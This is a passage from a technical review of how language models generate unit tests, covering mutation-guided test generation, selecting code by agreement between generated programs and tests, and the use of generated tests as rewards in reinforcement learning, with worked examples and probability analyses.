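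These models are small and old by current standards, and some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its summary gives 41% of tests as correct, but its detailed results give 13%. The paper also reports an average mutation score of 51% on a larger set that adds 1,000 functions with public tests, and it attributes the higher score to the models having memorized those tests. But for Gemma 3 4B, the added functions would need an average score above 100% to produce the reported figure, so the comparison can't be right as described.

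### Feeding undetected mutants back to the model

MUTGEN works in a loop:

1. A mutation tool makes mutants of the method. For each one, it records whether the existing tests detect it, run the changed line without noticing, or never run that line.
2. MUTGEN gives the model the method, a short summary of its purpose and a list of the undetected mutants, showing the changed line for each.
3. The model writes new tests aimed at those mutants.
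4. MUTGEN runs the new tests on the original method, asks the model to repair any that fail, and discards those that still fail.
5. The mutation tool runs again with the larger suite, and the loop continues with the mutants that remain.

For the date method, the list includes the line `if (day <= 1 || day > 30) return false;`, which points the model to the first of the month. MUTGEN's tests detected 70% of the method's 30 mutants after one round and all of them after two. Tests written with the plain prompt detected 53%, with no improvement through four rounds.

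Across all the methods, one round of MUTGEN scored 12 points higher than the plain prompt on HumanEval and 19 points higher on LeetCode. After four rounds, its scores reached 93.3% and 94.7%. Some of this gain comes from parts of MUTGEN other than the mutants. When the researchers switched off its parts one at a time, the summary that replaces the comments in the code made the largest difference.

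Like other tools that repair failing tests, MUTGEN treats the original method as correct. If the method returns a different value from the one a test expects, MUTGEN prompts the model to replace the expected value with the returned one, and to replace a failing `assertTrue` with `assertFalse`.

On faulty code, feedback from mutants could even lead to more tests that enforce the fault. In the faulty shipping function, the mutant that restores `>=` prompts the model to test an order of exactly 50, and the repair step then changes the test's expected result from 0, which is correct, to 5. Mutants can therefore help a model choose inputs to test, but they don't provide the correct outputs.

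### Where the loop stalls

After four rounds, 77 of the 1,144 HumanEval mutants and 101 of the 1,900 LeetCode mutants remained undetected. In 74 of these 178 cases, no test ran the changed line, partly because some lines can never run. In the other 104, tests ran the changed line, but no assertion detected the change.

The hardest mutants to detect in the HumanEval set were those that deleted a call to a method that returns nothing, and the tests detected only 18 of 26. Such a call may have an effect that doesn't show in the result. Wrong expected answers also made the loop less effective. Wang and colleagues examined 50 of the failing tests that the model couldn't repair and found a wrong assertion in 74% of them. Some of the unrepaired tests had come close to detecting a difficult mutant.

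No test can detect equivalent mutants, such as `> 49` in the shipping function, and no general procedure can identify them all. Wang and colleagues did not count them, so it is unclear how much higher their scores could have been.

Mutants written by a language model add to this problem. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, checked 381 of them by hand and found that 36% were equivalent to the original. In 93 cases, the model had only added a comment, sometimes describing a bug that the code did not contain. When prompted to judge whether each mutant was equivalent, the same model found 47% of the equivalent mutants, and 79% of those it flagged were equivalent. These figures rose to 96% and 95% when the researchers also automatically stripped the added comments and removed mutants identical to the original. Foster and colleagues acknowledge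 that the figures improved mostly because these equivalent mutants were so obvious.

### Mutation-guided tests at Meta

The mutants came from ACH, a tool that Meta built to protect its apps against particular types of fault. In the trial, which covered privacy faults, Llama 3.1 70B received an example of an earlier fault and wrote a similar one into a class. ACH kept the faulty version only if it built and the existing tests did not catch the fault. The model then wrote a test that had to pass on the original class and fail on the faulty version.

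Between October and December 2024, Meta ran ACH on 10,795 classes written in Kotlin, a language for Android apps. It produced 571 tests that each detected a fault no existing test had detected. Of these tests, 277 ran no new lines of code, so TestGen-LLM's coverage condition would have excluded them. TestGen-LLM produced tests for 32% of the classes and ACH for about 5%, but TestGen-LLM's tests detected only 2.4% of the mutants, while ACH's detected 15%. ACH had an advantage in this comparison because it wrote its tests to detect those mutants.

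Equivalent mutants take up computing time at Meta but not engineers' time, because an engineer sees a test only after it has detected a mutant. In review sessions for WhatsApp and Messenger, engineers accepted 73% of 191 tests, although they judged only 36% of the tests they rated to be relevant to privacy. They often accepted the others because those tests covered an awkward case or ran new code.

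Harman and colleagues count an ACH test as strong hardening once an engineer has accepted it, but this is justified only if the engineer has confirmed that the test's expected answer is correct. ACH keeps only passing tests, so, like other tools that do this, it can't reveal a fault already in the code.

### One model writes mutants, another writes tests

*Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents AdverTest, which uses one model to write tests and another to write mutants. After each round, the test writer receives the mutants that its tests missed. The mutant writer then adds more mutants on lines that no test has run and on lines where earlier mutants went undetected. AdverTest only prompts its models, unlike systems that train a test writer by reinforcement learning.

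Chang and colleagues measured detection of real faults as well as mutants. They used 200 faults from Defects4J and counted a fault as detected if at least one test revealed it. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in both roles, AdverTest detected 66.6% of the faults. HITS, which has a model write tests for one slice of a method at a time, detected 61.4% with the same model. EvoSuite had the highest coverage but detected 44.4%.

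An experiment with a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, compared types of feedback on 50 of these faults.

| What the test writer learns after its first attempt | Faults detected | Line coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, no further rounds | 26% | 69% |
| Which lines no test has run | 34% | 80% |
| That some mutants went undetected, without details | 40% | 78% |
| Undetected mutants made by fixed rules | 46% | 86% |
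| Undetected mutants written by a model | 54% | 88% |

Mutants were more useful feedback than coverage, probably because a changed line suggests a particular input to try. It is less certain that model-written mutants are better than rule-based ones, since the eight-point difference is only four faults. In a separate run with more rounds, detection rose from 35.3% to 67.6% on what the paper describes as the same faults. Because the runs had different starting points, it is safer to compare results only within each run.

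#### Mutants that recreate the fault

AdverTest and the tools it was compared with all generated their tests from the repaired code. This is a fair way to compare the tools, but the results probably overstate how many unknown faults the tools would find, because tests written from faulty code reveal far fewer faults.

Mutants made from the repaired code can also reveal the fault that the tests are supposed to find. One of the faults is in JFreeChart, a charting library, where a method failed when a block was wider than its container. The repaired method uses `Math.max` to prevent a negative width. Two of the 70 mutants undid this protection, for instance by replacing `Math.max` with `Math.min`, and so recreated the original fault. The test writer then produced a test with a block that was too wide. If the mutants had been made from the faulty method, there would have been no `Math.max` to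 change.

The same thing happened in a smaller trial on 12 recent Python faults. AdverTest detected 11 of them, but in one case the useful mutant altered an error-handling clause that existed only in the repaired version. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but say that, for most faults, no mutant changes code that the repair introduced. The results are therefore best read as evidence about whether AdverTest catches a fault that returns, not whether it finds the fault the first time.

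### Do mutation scores predict real faults?

Most of these tools rely on the idea that tests which detect small artificial faults, called mutants, will also detect real ones. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues tested this idea on 357 real faults from five Java projects. For 73% of the faults, tests that revealed the fault also detected additional mutants made by common rules. Another 10% would have needed stronger or new rules, and the remaining 17% had no matching mutants. Suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even when coverage was the same.

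Papadakis and colleagues later found that much of the link between mutation scores and the detection of real faults disappeared when they compared suites of the same size, since larger suites tend to catch more mutants and more real faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes had already reported a similar problem with coverage.

Zhao and colleagues repeated both analyses in July 2026, again with 318 Java methods and 13 model settings. The models wrote the tests from the repaired code. Across the 13 settings, the correlation between a model's average mutation score and the share of faults it detected was 0.86. With so few settings, the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.6 and 0.96. Suite size explained little of the correlation, which was still 0.83 when every suite had ten tests.

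For a single model, Zhao and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 methods at random, each with the suite the model had written for it, and compared each draw's average mutation score with the share of faults the suites detected. Draws with higher scores were only slightly more likely to have higher detection rates. So a mutation score can help someone choose between models, but a high score on one method is weak evidence that those tests would catch that method's real fault.

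Branch coverage and mutation score predicted the ranking of models equally well, each with a correlation of 0.86. Coverage was the poorer guide in the AdverTest experiment, but the two studies used it differently. A model that writes good tests will usually cover more branches as a result, so coverage can reflect its general ability. If a model is told to cover more lines, though, it can do so without checking anything new.

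#### More realistic mutants

Mutants could become better predictors if they resembled real faults more closely. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces SMART, which shows a model similar past faults before it writes each mutant and trains the model on mutants that behaved like real faults. Across 1,991 real Java faults, the tests that revealed the fault also detected a SMART mutant in 92.6% of cases, compared with 57.9% for an earlier method's mutants.

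This figure is easy to misread as the share of real faults that mutation-guided tests would catch. It only means that tests able to reveal the fault also detect a mutant. The reverse need not hold. A mutant that crashes on every input fails every test, including those that would miss the real fault. A stricter measure, the Ochiai coefficient, compares the set of tests that fail on the mutant, Fₘ, with the set that fail on the real fault, F_b:

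Ochiai = |Fₘ ∩ F_b| / √(|Fₘ| × |F_b|)

If one test reveals the fault and the mutant fails that test and three others, the coefficient is 1/√4 = 0.5. Identical sets of failing tests would give 1. SMART's average was 0.38, compared with 0.26 for the earlier method, so its mutants are more realistic but still mostly fail different tests from the real faults.

### Generated and human tests on 29 real faults

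*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, June 2026) compared generated and human-written tests on 29 past faults from open-source Python projects. Tests written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash revealed 20 of the faults, while the projects' human-written tests revealed 5. Coverage was similar over a wider set of 52 tasks that included these faults, with the generated tests running 88.5% of lines and the human tests 84.8%.

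However, the generator had access to the fix. For each fault, a search tool chose prompt material from a store that included a description of the fault and the differences between the faulty and repaired code. The human-written tests were general, and were written before the fault was known or without reference to it. One generated test, for a function in the video downloader youtube-dl that reads subtitle times, has a comment explaining why the "buggy version" will fail on the input `.5s`.

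Vathana and colleagues acknowledge this difference and present the result as evidence for generating tests when a developer fixes a fault. The result supports that use, since a developer who has just repaired the code can get a test that will catch the fault if it comes back. The generated tests were longer, however, averaging 31 lines compared with about 10 for the human ones. The comparison can't show that models are better than people at finding unknown faults, or even at writing tests for known ones, which would require giving human testers the same information. Vathana and colleagues expect the model's advantage to disappear without information about the fault, but they don't report testing this on the 29 faults.

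### Wrong programs that human-written tests had accepted

Two projects that rechecked programs that had passed a benchmark's own tests provide better evidence that generated tests add something to human-written ones. In EvalPlus, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) extended HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python tasks with an average of fewer than ten tests each. ChatGPT suggested inputs for each task, and a program altered them to produce many more. The expected answers came from reference solutions. The new suites averaged more than 760 tests per task.

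GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% with the new tests, so about one in seven of the programs that had passed was wrong. The researchers also found defects in 18 of the benchmark's own reference solutions and had to fix them before they could trust the expected answers. The models tested are long out of date, but the result shows how many faults a small human-written suite can miss even on simple tasks. It doesn't show how much the language model contributed to the new tests, since most of the inputs came from the automatic alterations.

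In UTBoost, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a model write additional tests for the SWE-bench benchmarks, whose tasks come from real software projects. They found 36 tasks whose existing tests were too weak and 345 repairs by coding agents that had wrongly been counted as correct. The corrections affected 24.4% of the entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and 40.9% of those on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of tasks.

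SWE-bench Verified therefore contains both tests that reject correct repairs, as OpenAI found, and tests that accept incorrect ones. A model can easily add tests for mistakes that the original tests miss, and these benchmarks already had a trusted solution to check the expected answers against. Someone with only several candidate programs, none known to be correct, has to get the expected answers another way.

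## Comparing many generated tests with many candidate programs

A model can write a hundred programs for one task almost as easily as one, along with hundreds of tests. Nobody knows in advance which programs and tests are correct, but running every program on every test produces a table of passes and fails, and the pattern is evidence about both.

Suppose a model writes four versions of the shipping function and five tests, and the last two tests wrongly assume that free shipping starts at 60.

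| Program | 50 gives 0 | 80 gives 0 | 30 gives 5 | 50 gives 5 | 55 gives 5 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: free from 50 | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 |
| 2: free from 50, written differently | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 |
| 3: free from 60 | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | 4 |
| 4: always charges 5 | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass | 3 |

A developer who only counts passes will choose program 3, which is incorrect. Two of its four passes come from tests that contain the same mistake it does. Programs 1 and 2 pass fewer tests, but they get the same results as each other on all five.

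### Rewarding agreement

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, turned this observation into a scoring rule. They put programs that pass exactly the same tests into one group and score each group as

score = number of programs in the group × number of tests they pass.

Programs 1 and 2 score 2 × 3 = 6, program 3 scores 1 × 4 = 4, and program 4 scores 1 × 3 = 3, so the rule selects the correct pair. The rule assumes that the programs and tests are independent random samples from the model and that two faulty programs rarely behave alike by chance.

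The same model wrote both the programs and the tests. With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, the strongest of the five models in the study, a randomly chosen program was correct on 47.0% of HumanEval tasks. Choosing from the largest group of programs with matching outputs raised this to 55.1%, and CodeT's rule raised it to 65.8%. Ten tests per task produced about half of CodeT's gain. But at least one of the 100 programs was correct on 92.1% of the tasks, so the rule often failed to choose a correct program when there was one. On CodeContests, a set of much harder competition problems, CodeT raised the success rate only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

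These models are long obsolete, but the rule remains a common point of comparison. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) compares its method with CodeT. The comparison uses up to 500 generated tests per HumanEval task but only 100 on LiveCodeBench, where longer problems make tests take more compute.

In one HumanEval task, a function must check that every number in a list is below a threshold. The correct group contained 61 programs that passed 218 tests. A second group of 30 programs wrongly accepted numbers equal to the threshold but passed 226 tests. Counting passed tests alone would have selected the faulty group, but CodeT's rule selected the correct one.

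The rule fails when the faulty group is large enough. For 53 of the 164 HumanEval tasks, an older model, code-cushman-001, wrote at least one correct program, but CodeT ranked another group first. Chen and colleagues examined these failures by hand and attributed about 80% of them to the model misunderstanding the task description. The rest had causes such as ambiguous descriptions or missing import statements. One ambiguous task asks for "sum( first index value, last index value)". This means adding the first and last numbers of a list, but the programs in the top-ranked group added up the whole list.

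If a fifth program in the shipping table also set the threshold at 60, that one addition would give the faulty group a score of 2 × 4 = 8, enough to beat the correct pair.

### When the scoring rule works

CodeT's product is a rule of thumb. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B4*, worked out what the best choice would be under a simple probability model. The model has four unknown quantities:

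- the share of programs that are correct
- the share of tests that are correct
- the chance that a faulty program passes a correct test
- the chance that a faulty program passes a wrong test

All correct programs behave identically, so they pass every correct test and fail every wrong one. Each result for a faulty program depends only on whether the test is correct, and the results are otherwise independent. The best choice is then the most probable assignment of "correct" and "faulty" to programs and tests, given the table. Nobody can compute it exactly, because nobody knows how likely different values of the four quantities are before seeing the table.

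B4 replaces this missing knowledge with assumptions. It takes each group in turn and supposes that its programs, and only those, are correct, and that the tests they pass, and only those, are correct. The group's score is

B(n₁ + 1, m₁ − n₁ + 1) × B(n₀ + 1, m₀ − n₀ + β) × B(x + α, N − x + 1) × B(y + α, M − y + 1).

Here B is the Beta function, a standard integral that appears when averaging over an unknown probability. The group contains x of the N programs and passes y of the M tests. Programs outside the group are run on supposedly correct tests m₁ times, passing n₁ times, and on supposedly wrong tests m₀ times, passing n₀ times. A larger α favors larger groups, and a larger β favors explanations in which faulty programs rarely pass wrong tests.

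Faulty programs that five models wrote for HumanEval seldom passed wrong tests, which is why B4 uses a large β. The table below gives the percentage of tasks on which each method chose a correct program. OpenAI's Codex (code-davinci-002) wrote the programs and tests, and the figures cover only tasks with both correct and faulty programs.

| Tasks | Random | Most passes | Largest group | CodeT | B4 |
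|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 39.2 | 57.8 | 55.0 | 71.7 | 73.1 |
| MBPP | 55.1 | 70.5 | 71.9 | 80.0 | 81.3 |
| APPS, introductory | 36.2 | 46.4 | 41.6 | 59.5 | 63.7 |
| APPS, competition | 7.9 | 16.8 | 3.1 | 17.3 | 25.2 |

B4 helps most where correct programs are rare. On the competition problems, choosing from the largest group is worse than choosing at random. Shared misreadings of the problem may explain some of this, but programs that fail every test also form a group, which can be large on hard problems.

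#### More programs and more tests

According to the analysis, counting passes, one of the simpler rules, works better with more correct tests but worse with more faulty programs, because each additional faulty program might match the correct ones by luck.

Generating more programs makes CodeT's rule more reliable only if the correct group has the highest expected score. Suppose 20% of programs are correct and pass 30 tests, while 16% share a misreading of the task and pass 40. For every 100 programs, the correct group scores 20 × 30 = 600 and the faulty group scores 16 × 40 = 640. The correct group might still score higher by chance when there are only a few programs, but with thousands, the rule will almost certainly choose the faulty group.

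B4 has the same weakness. With α and β both set to 10, as in the paper's worked example, the correct pair in the shipping table scores 3.6 times as high as program 3. Adding the second program with a threshold of 60 makes the faulty pair score about 74 times as high as the correct pair. With one of the settings used on the benchmarks (α = 1,000 and β = 10,000), program 3 outscores the correct pair even on its own, because B4 then assigns a very low probability to faulty programs passing wrong tests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this probability rises when a model misinterprets a task, but they consider the assumption worthwhile because it improves results on average.

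#### Better calculation doesn't fix poor evidence

B4 simplifies its calculation by treating the programs in a group as either all correct or all faulty. *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* (Cai, 2026) tested whether calculating each program's probability of being correct exactly would change which program is chosen. The main test used 1,345 saved tables, each with 16 programs, from CoSPlay, a system that improves programs and tests together. With B4's three standard settings, the exact calculation never changed the choice.

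In 774 of the 1,345 tables (58%), no program passed the separate held-out tests, so no selection rule could have succeeded. In another 156, at least two programs passed all the held-out tests but differed in which generated tests they passed. B4 assumes that correct programs never differ in this way, but the held-out tests were incomplete, so some of these programs may have been faulty.

In one table, one program passed all 15 generated tests and 12 others had identical results. All 16 programs failed at least one held-out test, so neither passing every generated test nor belonging to a large group meant that a program was correct.

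More tests make the grouping more accurate. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) proves that, as the number of sampled tests grows, grouping programs by their outputs approaches grouping them by their behavior on every test that could be drawn. But programs that misread the task in the same way also behave the same way, so a faulty group can still rank first even when the grouping is perfect.

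### Filtering tests without a reference solution

The same table can be used to choose tests instead of programs. Taherkhani and colleagues do this in ConVerTest, the system that includes the voting on test completions described earlier. It has four steps:

1. The model writes tests using that voting method.
2. It separately writes candidate programs. For each, it asks itself questions about the logic and edge cases, answers them, and revises the program if it finds a problem.
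3. ConVerTest runs every program on every test, groups the programs by their results, and scores each group as the number of tests passed times the square root of the number of programs.
4. It takes a program from the top group as a stand-in for the reference solution, keeps the tests that this program passes and discards the rest.

The square root keeps a large group of mediocre programs from ranking first just because of its size. In the shipping table, it narrows the correct pair's lead to a score of 4.2 against 4.0.

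The table shows the share of tests that passed on the reference solution before and after filtering, for the same models and Python tasks as in the earlier results. The last column shows how many of the correct tests remained after filtering.

| Model and tasks | Before filtering | After filtering | Correct tests kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, BigCodeBench-Hard | 76% | 91% | 91% |
| GPT-5-mini, BigCodeBench-Hard | 72% | 86% | 95% |
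| Gemma 12B, BigCodeBench-Hard | 51% | 90% | 90% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, Less Basic Python Problems | 73% | 88% | 93% |
| GPT-5-mini, Less Basic Python Problems | 77% | 84% | 96% |
| Gemma 12B, Less Basic Python Problems | 53% | 84% | 89% |

The filter removed most of the wrong tests in nearly every case, and mutation scores fell by at most two points. Gemma's tests gained the most because so many of them had been wrong. When the researchers replaced the self-checked programs with ordinary ones, the share of correct tests that the filter kept fell by 2 to 12 points, but the surviving tests were about as likely to be correct as before.

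ConVerTest resembles the pass-only filter that many test generators use, except that it runs the tests on a program chosen from several instead of on the code under test. This is an improvement when the chosen program is correct, but a faulty choice causes the same harm as running a pass-only filter on faulty code. An average over all tests can hide the tasks where this happens. Taherkhani and colleagues acknowledge that agreement may not indicate correctness if several wrong outputs are consistent with each other.

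### How many votes are enough

In majority voting among tests, each test counts as one vote for every program that passes it, so the program that passes the most tests wins. *CVeDRL* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives how many tests such a vote needs. As before, a is the chance that correct code passes a test, and b is the chance that faulty code passes it.

They assume that a correct program fails only when the test's expected answer is wrong. A faulty program fails only when the expected answer is right and the test also reaches the fault. They use the tests' branch coverage, g, as an estimate of the chance of reaching the fault. This gives

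b = 1 − a × g.

A pass raises confidence in a program only if a is greater than b, which means a > 1/(1 + g). Just over half of the expected answers have to be right with 97% branch coverage, and more than two thirds with 50% coverage.

Next, compare one correct program with one faulty program over M independent tests. On average, the correct program leads by M(a − b) votes. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent results is likely to stray from its average, puts the chance that the faulty program draws level or wins at no more than

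e^(−M(a − b)²/2).

With F faulty programs, the chance that any of them does so is at most F times as large. To keep it below a chosen level δ, it is enough to have

M ≥ 2 ln(F/δ) / (a − b)².

Better tests therefore greatly reduce the number needed, because doubling the gap between a and b cuts that number to a quarter. Adding candidate programs raises it relatively little, because F appears inside a logarithm. For 100 programs written by GPT-4o-mini for HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, the formula gives about 70 tests if 70% of expected answers are right, and just over 20 if 85% are. In the experiments, the results for a small test-writing model leveled off at about ten tests.

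These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. Branch coverage is a poor estimate of the chance of reaching a fault. Two correct tests with orders of 30 and 80 run every branch of the shipping function, so a and g are both 1 and the formula gives a b of 0. But both tests pass on the faulty version with `>` in place of `>=`, so the real b is 1. The formula can also overestimate b, because it assumes that a faulty program always passes a test with a wrong expected answer. Many wrong tests are invalid and fail on faulty programs too.

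The formula also assumes that errors in different tests are independent. If ten tests all come from one misreading, each still counts as a separate vote, even though together they provide little more evidence than a single test.

#### Requiring every test to pass

A stricter rule accepts a program only if it passes all the tests. If each test's expected answer is right with probability a and errors are independent, a suite of k tests has no wrong answers with probability aᵏ. For a = 0.9 and k = 10, this is about 0.35, so about 65% of suites contain at least one wrong answer and reject every correct program. With 20 tests, that share rises to about 88%.

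ConVerTest's improvement for Gemma on BigCodeBench-Hard, from 51% to 90% correct tests, would raise the share of ten-test suites without an error from 0.1% to 35% if errors were independent. That is still too low for a rule that requires a program to pass every test. Errors probably cluster in difficult tasks, which would make error-free suites more common than this calculation suggests. Voting and grouping avoid the problem because one wrong test can't reject a program.

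### The limit set by shared errors

Suppose that the tests always accept correct code, and that a faulty program passes each test with probability b, independently of the others. The faulty program then passes all k tests with probability bᵏ, which shrinks quickly as k grows.

Now suppose that a share c of the faulty programs rests on a misreading that the tests share. These programs pass every test. The remaining share, 1 − c, still has to pass by luck. The chance that a faulty program passes all k tests is therefore

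c + (1 − c)bᵏ.

The second part shrinks toward zero as k grows, but the total never falls below c. By Bayes' theorem,

P(correct given k passes) = p / (p + (1 − p)(c + (1 − c)bᵏ)).

Here is how confidence grows with p = 0.7 and b = 0.5.

| Tests passed | No shared errors (c = 0) | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.948 | 0.879 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
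| 100 | almost 1 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

Of 1,000 programs, 700 are correct and 300 are faulty. With c = 0.1, 30 of the faulty programs share the tests' misreading and pass however many tests there are. Confidence that a passing program is correct therefore can't exceed 700/730, or 0.96. Ten tests almost reach that limit, and another ninety add practically nothing. Someone who assumed that the tests were independent would expect about one in 2,400 of the programs that pass ten tests to be faulty, but the actual figure is one in 24.

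The example favors the tests, because a suite built on a misreading would often reject correct programs for the same task. The limit is also lower when fewer programs are correct. With p = 0.3 and c = 0.3, confidence never exceeds 0.59.

#### Why independent authors fail together

People who work separately still make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of a program from one specification, then ran them on a million random inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so agreement between separately written programs is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems.

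Repeated samples from one language model are even less likely to be independent, since the model is given the same description each time. In the CodeT results, code-cushman-001 wrote a correct program for roughly 42 of HumanEval's 164 tasks, about a quarter, where the rule ranked another group first because of misunderstandings. This suggests that shared misunderstandings were common for that model, but it isn't an estimate of c, which is a share of faulty programs, not of tasks.

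Having a different model write the tests may help. In the CodeT study, replacing a model's own tests with ones from code-davinci-002 improved selection by 2 to 4 points for the other two OpenAI models, and by 6 to 16 points for two models from other developers. But code-davinci-002 also wrote better tests, so the gain doesn't show that the models made different mistakes. A second model lowers c only to the extent that it interprets the task differently from the first.

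### Looking for disagreement

*LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool called TrickCatcher, which instead starts from a program that passes all its existing tests but may still be faulty. In one example, a program should check whether three numbers are 5, 5 and 7 in some order, but it only checks whether they add up to 17. It passes four existing tests but wrongly outputs yes for 5, 4 and 8.

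TrickCatcher gives a model the description and the program and asks it to repair any fault it finds. TrickCatcher repeats this to get several variants and drops those that fail the existing tests. The model also writes a small program that generates valid inputs, because when it wrote inputs directly, 40% of them broke the task's rules. TrickCatcher then runs the original program and the variants on each input.

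TrickCatcher ignores every variant output that matches the original program's and takes the most common of the rest as the expected answer. It doesn't take a majority vote over all the outputs because the model is given the original program, and the variants it writes often repeat the same fault. For example, if the original and four variants output yes for the input 5, 4 and 8, and a fifth variant outputs no, TrickCatcher writes a test that expects no.

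The researchers tested it with GPT-3.5 on 366 faulty programs written by people and 151 written by models. They compared it with an adapted version of an earlier tool, Differential Prompting, which generates its variants from the description alone and uses majority voting. Both tools used ten variants. In the table, precision is the share of reported failures that were real, and recall is how often the tests exposed a fault.

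| Faulty programs | Voting: recall | Voting: precision | TrickCatcher: recall | TrickCatcher: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, C++ | 15.5% | 60.8% | 29.4% | 69.6% |
| Human-written, Python | 23.2% | 70.3% | 29.1% | 77.8% |
| Model-written, Python | 22.3% | 90.4% | 37.1% | 83.1% |

For the C++ programs, raising the number of variants from two to ten lowered the voting tool's recall from 21.0% to 15.5%, while its precision rose from 26.4% to 60.8%. Having more variants vote removed many false alarms, but the majority also outvoted more of the variants that had the right answer. TrickCatcher's recall rose from 25.1% to 29.4%, with almost no change in precision.

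The two tools differ in several ways, so Liu and colleagues also changed the voting rule alone, using the same ten variants and the same kind of inputs. Ignoring outputs that matched the original program's raised recall from 16% to 22% and precision from 48% to 59%. Variants could help even if they were partly faulty. Among those that gave the right answer for a fault-revealing test, 23% in the human-written set and 15% in the model-written set were wrong on some other input.

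If the original program is correct, trusting disagreement lets any faulty variant raise a false alarm. On correct programs, TrickCatcher's average number of false alarms from wrong expected answers rose from 2.6 with two variants to 5.0 with ten. The voting tool's average fell from 14.0 to 1.7, although it raised about 27 more through invalid inputs. TrickCatcher's rule therefore suits programs that someone already has reason to think are faulty.

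TrickCatcher also misses any fault that every variant shares with the original program, because all the outputs then match and it discards the input. When the outputs differ on a task that allows only one answer, at least one of the programs must be wrong, so the input is worth a person's attention even if the expected answer turns out to be wrong.

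## Generated tests as rewards for training code-writing models

Reinforcement learning uses test results to train the model that writes the programs, rather than only to choose among finished programs. The model writes several programs for a task, and software runs each one on the tests. A program usually earns a reward of 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the model more likely to write the rewarded programs.

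Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. GRPO compares each program's reward, r, with the rewards of the other programs written for the same task:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight shipping functions pass, those two each have an advantage of 1.73 and the other six each have −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write functions like the two that passed and less likely to write functions like the six that failed. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. An invalid test, which fails every program, therefore wastes a task, but the model doesn't learn anything wrong from it.

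This kind of training needs tests for thousands of tasks. Programming competitions provide many tasks, but the sites that run them rarely publish their tests, so developers have to generate their own.

### Where the expected outputs come from

| How the tests are made | What people still supply |
|---|---|
| A model writes the inputs and the outputs | The task description |
| A model writes the inputs, and a reference solution supplies the outputs | The description and a program that someone has checked |
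| A model writes the inputs, and a majority of sampled programs supplies the outputs | The task description |

When a model writes both the inputs and the expected outputs, only the problem description ties the tests to the right answer. Some systems lack even an independent description. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which a model writes the tasks, solutions and tests.

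In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that tests written by models mostly err by rejecting correct programs, while existing benchmark tests mostly err by accepting faulty ones. In one study they cite, 61.9% of model-written tests for code repairs were defective and rejected even the reference repair. The results from *VerifierBench* fit this pattern, as models' checkers accepted 21% to 70% of valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones.

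Using a reference solution to compute the expected outputs removes most wrong ones. For competition problems, the reference is typically a human-written program that the competition site accepted. The model still chooses the inputs, so its tests can miss faults or break the task's rules. If the input is supposed to be a list of distinct numbers but a test includes duplicates, the reference may return a meaningless answer, and other correct programs may return a different one.

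Majority voting needs no reference, but it rewards a program for agreeing with the model's other programs. The measurements Gupta and Joshi collect come mainly from mathematics. In one study, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of problems at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were correct, because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong majority answer and so correctly went unrewarded. Rewards would probably be less accurate for programs that output only yes or no, since faulty ones would often agree by chance.

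Training can also make a shared mistake more common. In another run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. In one experiment, obtaining trusted outside answers for 20% of the problems prevented such a collapse, but only when the researchers chose the problems deliberately rather than at random.

### Errors that are the same for every program

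Let p be the chance that the model writes a correct program for a task. With perfect tests, the expected reward is p, and training follows its gradient, ∇p, the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises p fastest. Now suppose that every correct program passes with chance a and every faulty program with chance b, whatever the program looks like. The expected reward is then

R = pa + (1 − p)b = b + (a − b)p.

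Changing the model's parameters changes p but not a or b, so

∇R = (a − b)∇p.

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.4, the learning signal is half as strong as with perfect tests but points in the same direction. If a equals b, the signal is zero, and if b is larger than a, training makes the model worse.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches the same condition from a more detailed model of training. In its experiments, Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, was trained on corrupted rewards to write Python. Accuracy rose during training when a − b was positive and fell when it was negative.

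The formula is exact if training only subtracts the group mean from each reward. As Gupta and Joshi note, GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds another factor. For a large group, the standard deviation is √(R(1 − R)), and the relative strength of the signal becomes

(a − b) × √(p(1 − p)) / √(R(1 − R)).

With the same a and b, the signal is about half as strong as with perfect tests when the model solves a task half the time, but only a tenth as strong when it solves the task once in 100 attempts. Random errors therefore weaken the signal most on hard tasks, where the few real successes are mixed with many accidental passes.

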